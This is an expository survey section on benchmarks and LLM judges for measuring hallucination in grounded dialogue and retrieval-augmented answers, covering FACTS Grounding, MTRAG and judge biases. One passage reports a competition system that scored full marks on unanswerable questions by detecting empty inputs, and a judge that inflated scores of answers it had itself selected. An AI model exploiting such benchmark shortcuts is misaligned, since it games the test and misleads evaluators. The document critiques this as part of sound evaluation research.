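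### Six kinds of metric on four datasets

Kulkarni and colleagues compared six kinds of metric, from word overlap to a language model judge, on BEGIN, HaluEval, FaithDial and TruthfulQA. They used 37 language models from five families to write responses for FaithDial and TruthfulQA. BEGIN and HaluEval came with labelled responses, so they could measure the metrics' agreement with labels only on those two.

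The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but the appendix lists it as GPT-4o mini, a smaller, cheaper model. The judge's prompt for BEGIN offers five options. A response counts as hallucinated if it adds to K, or if it contradicts K or the conversation. The table shows average agreement over three parts of BEGIN and two of HaluEval. "Ensemble" statistically combines the other five scores.

| Metric | Published average | Measure used for it | Average weighted F1 |
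|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | weighted F1 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.72 | area under precision-recall curve | 0.73 |
| Q² | 0.68 | area under precision-recall curve | 0.57 |
| FaithDial critic | 0.67 | weighted F1 | 0.67 |
| Knowledge-BERTScore | 0.65 | area under precision-recall curve | 0.66 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.50 | area under precision-recall curve | 0.54 |

The published averages mix two measures, so ranking the metrics by them means little. With weighted F1 for every metric, Q² drops from third place to fifth, but that result is also doubtful. Kulkarni and colleagues say they chose the cut-off that maximised each continuous metric's weighted F1. Yet Q² scores only 0.40 on CMU-DoG, where a cut-off that flagged every response would score 0.75, so they must have set its cut-off in some other way.

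The judge also scored lower than other metrics on some datasets. On HaluEval's question-answering part, Q² reached 0.87 and the judge 0.66. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the critic reached 0.83 and the judge 0.77.

Results on HaluEval expose the "mirage" that BEGIN's uneven labels create. UniEval's consistency metric, one of the metrics that flagged almost everything, scored 0.75 on CMU-DoG but 0.40 and 0.36 on the two parts of HaluEval, where only half of the responses are hallucinated. The uneven labels also make metrics seem to agree. A metric that flags everything is right about every hallucination that a good metric finds, so the two share many correct answers even though the first cannot tell hallucinated responses from faithful ones.

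The judge made the opposite error on Topical-Chat. About 3,120 of the 3,805 responses were hallucinated, but it flagged only 1,993, so it missed at least 1,100. The prompt includes an option for differences that "don't matter from the perspective of factuality", and the judge may have chosen it for opinions and personal remarks, which BEGIN counts as unsupported.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests long answers about long documents. It has 1,719 requests, half of them private, and each comes with a document. The documents average 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and can reach 32,000. That average is many times the length of K in any of the dialogue datasets. The requests are single prompts rather than conversations, and the model must answer from the document alone.

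A model could score well by giving vague answers. Asked why a company's revenue fell, it might answer that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which the document supports. The benchmark therefore has two stages (Google DeepMind, 2024). A quality judge first checks whether the response answers the request, and a grounding judge then checks the responses that pass. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each served as both judges. A response failed the quality check only if all three models rejected it. The quality check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

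Cases like the recited sentence about Chanel No. 5 call for this kind of quality check, but the three judges did it poorly, with macro F1 scores between 55 and 61 out of 100 against human labels. Requiring all three to agree limits the check to the clearest failures.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests from the first version but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the prompt. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The best score in the first version was 83.6%, but because the judges changed, the lower scores do not show that models became less faithful.

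Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges on 320 human-labeled responses. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall they report.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses caught | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Grounded responses wrongly rejected | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |
| Accuracy (%) | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Macro F1 | 65.3 | 65.2 |

These results are weak. People found 78.8% of the responses grounded, so accepting every response would be 78.8% accurate. That is higher than either judge, although it would catch no ungrounded responses. When a judge rejected a response, people agreed only about four times in ten. The two judges together would give this set a score of 70.3%, lower than the 78.8% based on people's ratings.

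Long documents and responses make the task hard, and some of the human labels may be wrong. A difference of a few points on this leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

### Prompt wording, outside facts and a judge's own answers

Before choosing their prompts, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven templates with each of the three original judges, on about 400 labelled responses. The table shows three of the templates with GPT-4o.

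| What the prompt asks for | Ungrounded responses accepted (%) | Grounded responses rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 93.6 | 1.2 | 84.7 | 51.5 |
| A label for each sentence | 32.3 | 17.2 | 80.5 | 69.7 |
| A label for each sentence, then a second check | 17.7 | 39.2 | 64.0 | 57.6 |

When GPT-4o gave one verdict on each whole response, it judged nearly all of them to be grounded. It still had the highest accuracy of the three judges, because most of the responses were grounded. Labelling each sentence worked much better for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, had a macro F1 of only 56.0 with that template and 70.2 with a different one, so a prompt that suits one judge can be a poor choice for another.

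Choosing the best of seven templates on one test set also makes a judge look better than it is. On the later set of 320 responses, the three original judges scored between 53 and 60 with the first version's prompt, compared with about 70 in the original test. The drop may also be partly because the newer responses were harder to judge.

A judge can also rely on world knowledge to accept a true statement that the source does not contain. One version of the sentence-by-sentence prompt instructs the judge to be very strict and to use no world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". GPT-4o accepted 32.3% of ungrounded responses with this version and 53.2% with a more lenient one. Claude accepted 33.9% and 46.8%, and Gemini accepted 56.5% and 69.4%. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the ban on outside facts may account for only part of the improvement.

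Judges tend to favour their own responses. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. This preference is small compared with the differences between judges. For example, Claude scored its own responses to the public requests at 87.7%, while GPT-4o scored them at 72.7%. Claude ranked itself first on those requests but fourth on the private ones.

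Averaging over judges from several companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The second version has no judge from Anthropic, and the four models with the highest grounding scores all come from Google and OpenAI, which supply the judges. That could be a coincidence, since several other OpenAI models scored far below Claude.

### Retrieval over many turns: MTRAG

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) is IBM's benchmark for conversations in which a system retrieves new passages as the topic changes. Annotators talked to a live system, replaced poor passages and corrected its answers. The resulting 110 conversations average 7.7 turns and cover Wikipedia articles, financial advice, government websites and technical documentation. The corrected answers serve as references.

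The benchmark reports three scores side by side:

- **Faithfulness judge.** This is the RAGAS share of supported claims, and it needs no reference.
- **Reference judge.** Four language models compare the response with the reference and the passages, and rate it from 1 to 10. The median counts.
- **Overlap-based score.** This combines three automatic measures. R is BERTScore recall, or how much of the reference's content the response covers. P is BERTScore precision against the passages, or how close the response stays to them. L is ROUGE-L, which looks for the reference's word sequences in the response.

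The overlap-based score is the harmonic mean of its parts:

score = 3 / (1/R + 1/P + 1/L)

The smallest component, usually L, affects the score most. A response with R = 0.8, P = 0.7 and L = 0.3 scores 0.50. If a paraphrase keeps R and P the same but halves L to 0.15, the score falls to 0.32, even though the passages support both responses equally well.

All three scores treat refusals the same way. A separate judge, which is over 97% accurate, decides whether the response says "I don't know". A refusal gets 1 if the passages do not contain the answer and 0 if they do. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question gets 0. This avoids the fault that BEGIN revealed, where metrics rated admitting ignorance below making something up.

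People also rated responses to 159 of the questions. Correlations with human ratings of faithfulness ranged from 0.27 to 0.69 across the two BERTScore and ROUGE-type measures, the judges and their combinations. Katsis and colleagues found that the RAGAS judge and BERTScore precision against the passages both tracked faithfulness well, so here a comparison with K that takes little compute was a reasonable alternative to a judge.

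Neither kind of faithfulness score shows which answer people prefer. The RAGAS judge's score correlated at 0.01 with human preference between responses, the overlap-based score at 0.24, and the reference judge's score at 0.33. These results support keeping several scores.

In *MTRAG-UN*, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) added 666 harder tasks, with more vague or unanswerable questions. They replaced GPT-4o mini with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a judge, and agreement with people stayed the same or improved slightly. The table gives some results for models that received the right passages.

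| Response | Faithfulness judge | Reference judge | Overlap-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 30B | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Two of the three parts of the overlap-based score compare the reference with itself, so its 0.89 is not a realistic target for models. GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the judges, leads on every score. It beats the next model by 0.08 on the reference judge, but by only 0.02 on faithfulness and 0.01 on overlap. Bias toward its own answers might explain some of the larger gap.

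### Choosing answers with a judge

A judge can also pick the answer the user sees. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, won a competition based on MTRAG this way. Seven language models each answered a question, GPT-4o mini rated the answers for faithfulness, and the system returned the highest-rated one. On answerable questions, this raised the faithfulness score from 0.922, for a random choice among the seven, to 0.998. The combined score of all three metrics rose much less, from 0.760 to 0.785.

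GPT-4o mini both selected the answers and scored them in the test that gave a faithfulness score of 0.998. Over all questions, the team's own judge gave the system a faithfulness score of 0.98, while the organisers' judge gave it 0.93. Selecting for a high rating favours faithful answers, but also answers that the judge wrongly rates as faithful. Wen and colleagues' low slot error rates had the same weakness.

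Bondarenko and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Their judge sometimes preferred longer answers, and sometimes chose a confident answer to a vague question when asking the user for clarification would have been better. Every unanswerable question in the competition came with no passages, so a program could get full marks on these questions by checking for an empty input, which is what the team's system did. An assistant in real use would more often have to detect that the passages it found are irrelevant.

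### Newer judges on dialogue

Language-model judges from 2026 agree with people more on some tests than on others. *SimXAI* (2026) studies a system that discusses a prediction model's output with the user. Its judge agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on whether a response was faithful to the system's tool outputs. Agreement on whether a question depended on earlier turns was also about 90% in one domain, but 76.6% in another.

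*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tests a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies from retrieved text. GPT-5.4 and human raters scored the groundedness of its replies from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost identical, at 1.667 for GPT-5.4 and 1.632 for the human raters, but their weighted kappa was only 0.40. The judge is therefore better suited to estimating the chatbot's average score than to assessing single replies.

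People can agree much more closely than that. In *Efficient Data Generation for Source-grounded Information-seeking Dialogs*, Golany, Galgani and colleagues (2024) had annotators check answers about meetings against the transcripts. Pairs of annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.90. The comparison is rough because the data and scales differ, but it suggests that a kappa of 0.40 does not simply mean the task is impossible.

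The choice of judge also matters. Kochelka and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings matched 540 human labels more closely. On 108 new examples, DeepSeek's agreement with human labels (weighted kappa) fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi K3, with the same prompt, stayed at 0.71. The revisions had probably fitted DeepSeek to the original examples. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels on both sets, but running it on all their data would have cost too much.

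Cost also limits larger benchmarks. For each model it tests, the first version of FACTS Grounding needs up to 5,157 grounding calls (three judges for each of 1,719 requests), each including a full document. That comes to about 13 million input tokens, not counting the quality check.

### Copied wording and distant evidence

In BEGIN's density test, every metric scored copied but unsupported responses higher than supported paraphrases. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, looked for a similar bias in five newer evaluators. Two were general language models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three were smaller models trained to check claims. They tested the evaluators on 11 datasets of human-labeled claims from summaries, answers and retrieval systems.

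They measured copying as the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also occur in the source. In the earlier pancake example, that share is 5/6 (0.83) for the false claim "American pancakes are similar to Scotch eggs" and 1/5 (0.20) for the true claim "They're a lot like drop scones".

All five evaluators were worse at detecting unsupported claims when the copied share was high. For summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group with the most copying. They also rejected supported claims more often when the wording differed from the source. So judges can have the same weakness as overlap metrics, even though in principle they compare meanings.

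Some of this pattern may come from the difficulty of the examples rather than bias in the evaluators. An unsupported claim that copies most of its source usually differs from it in one small detail, which a careful person could also miss. A cleaner test would present the same false detail once in the source's wording and once in other words, then check whether the evaluator's verdict changes. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the poorer results on paraphrases, though judging a paraphrase can also require more inference. The evaluators were models from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may do better.

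Long sources are also a problem because some evaluators can read only a few hundred words at a time. A program therefore cuts the document into pieces and accepts a claim if any single piece supports it. If one piece gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives the release date of his album, neither piece alone supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the whole document does.

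Godbole and Jia tested the effect of splitting documents by giving one evaluator both the full documents and pieces of them. When a claim's wording came from more than one piece, splitting the document changed over 10% of verdicts to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Judges that read the whole document avoid this error.

### Correcting a judge's average

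Two evaluators with similar overall accuracy can assess the same system differently. GPT-4 Turbo and the best of the trained checkers averaged 76.2% and 77.4% accuracy when supported and unsupported claims counted equally. But on 5 of 14 sets of claims, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's share of faulty responses by 29.8 percentage points, while other evaluators overestimated error rates on the same data.

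If people label a sample, a developer can correct the average. Let d be the share of ungrounded responses that the judge flags, a the share of grounded responses that it wrongly flags, and f the share of all responses that it flags. Then the estimated share of ungrounded responses is

e = (f − a) / (d − a)

In the FACTS test, GPT-5 had d = 46/68 = 0.68 and a = 69/252 = 0.27. If it flags 30% of a new system's responses, the corrected estimate is 6.5%.

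The correction works only if d and a stay the same for the new system. Godbole and Jia found that they vary widely between datasets, and a judge that favours copied wording would also have different rates for a system that copies and one that paraphrases. If GPT-5 flagged only 25% of the new system's responses, the formula would give a negative share. The developer would then know that the old rates no longer apply and that people need to label some of its responses.
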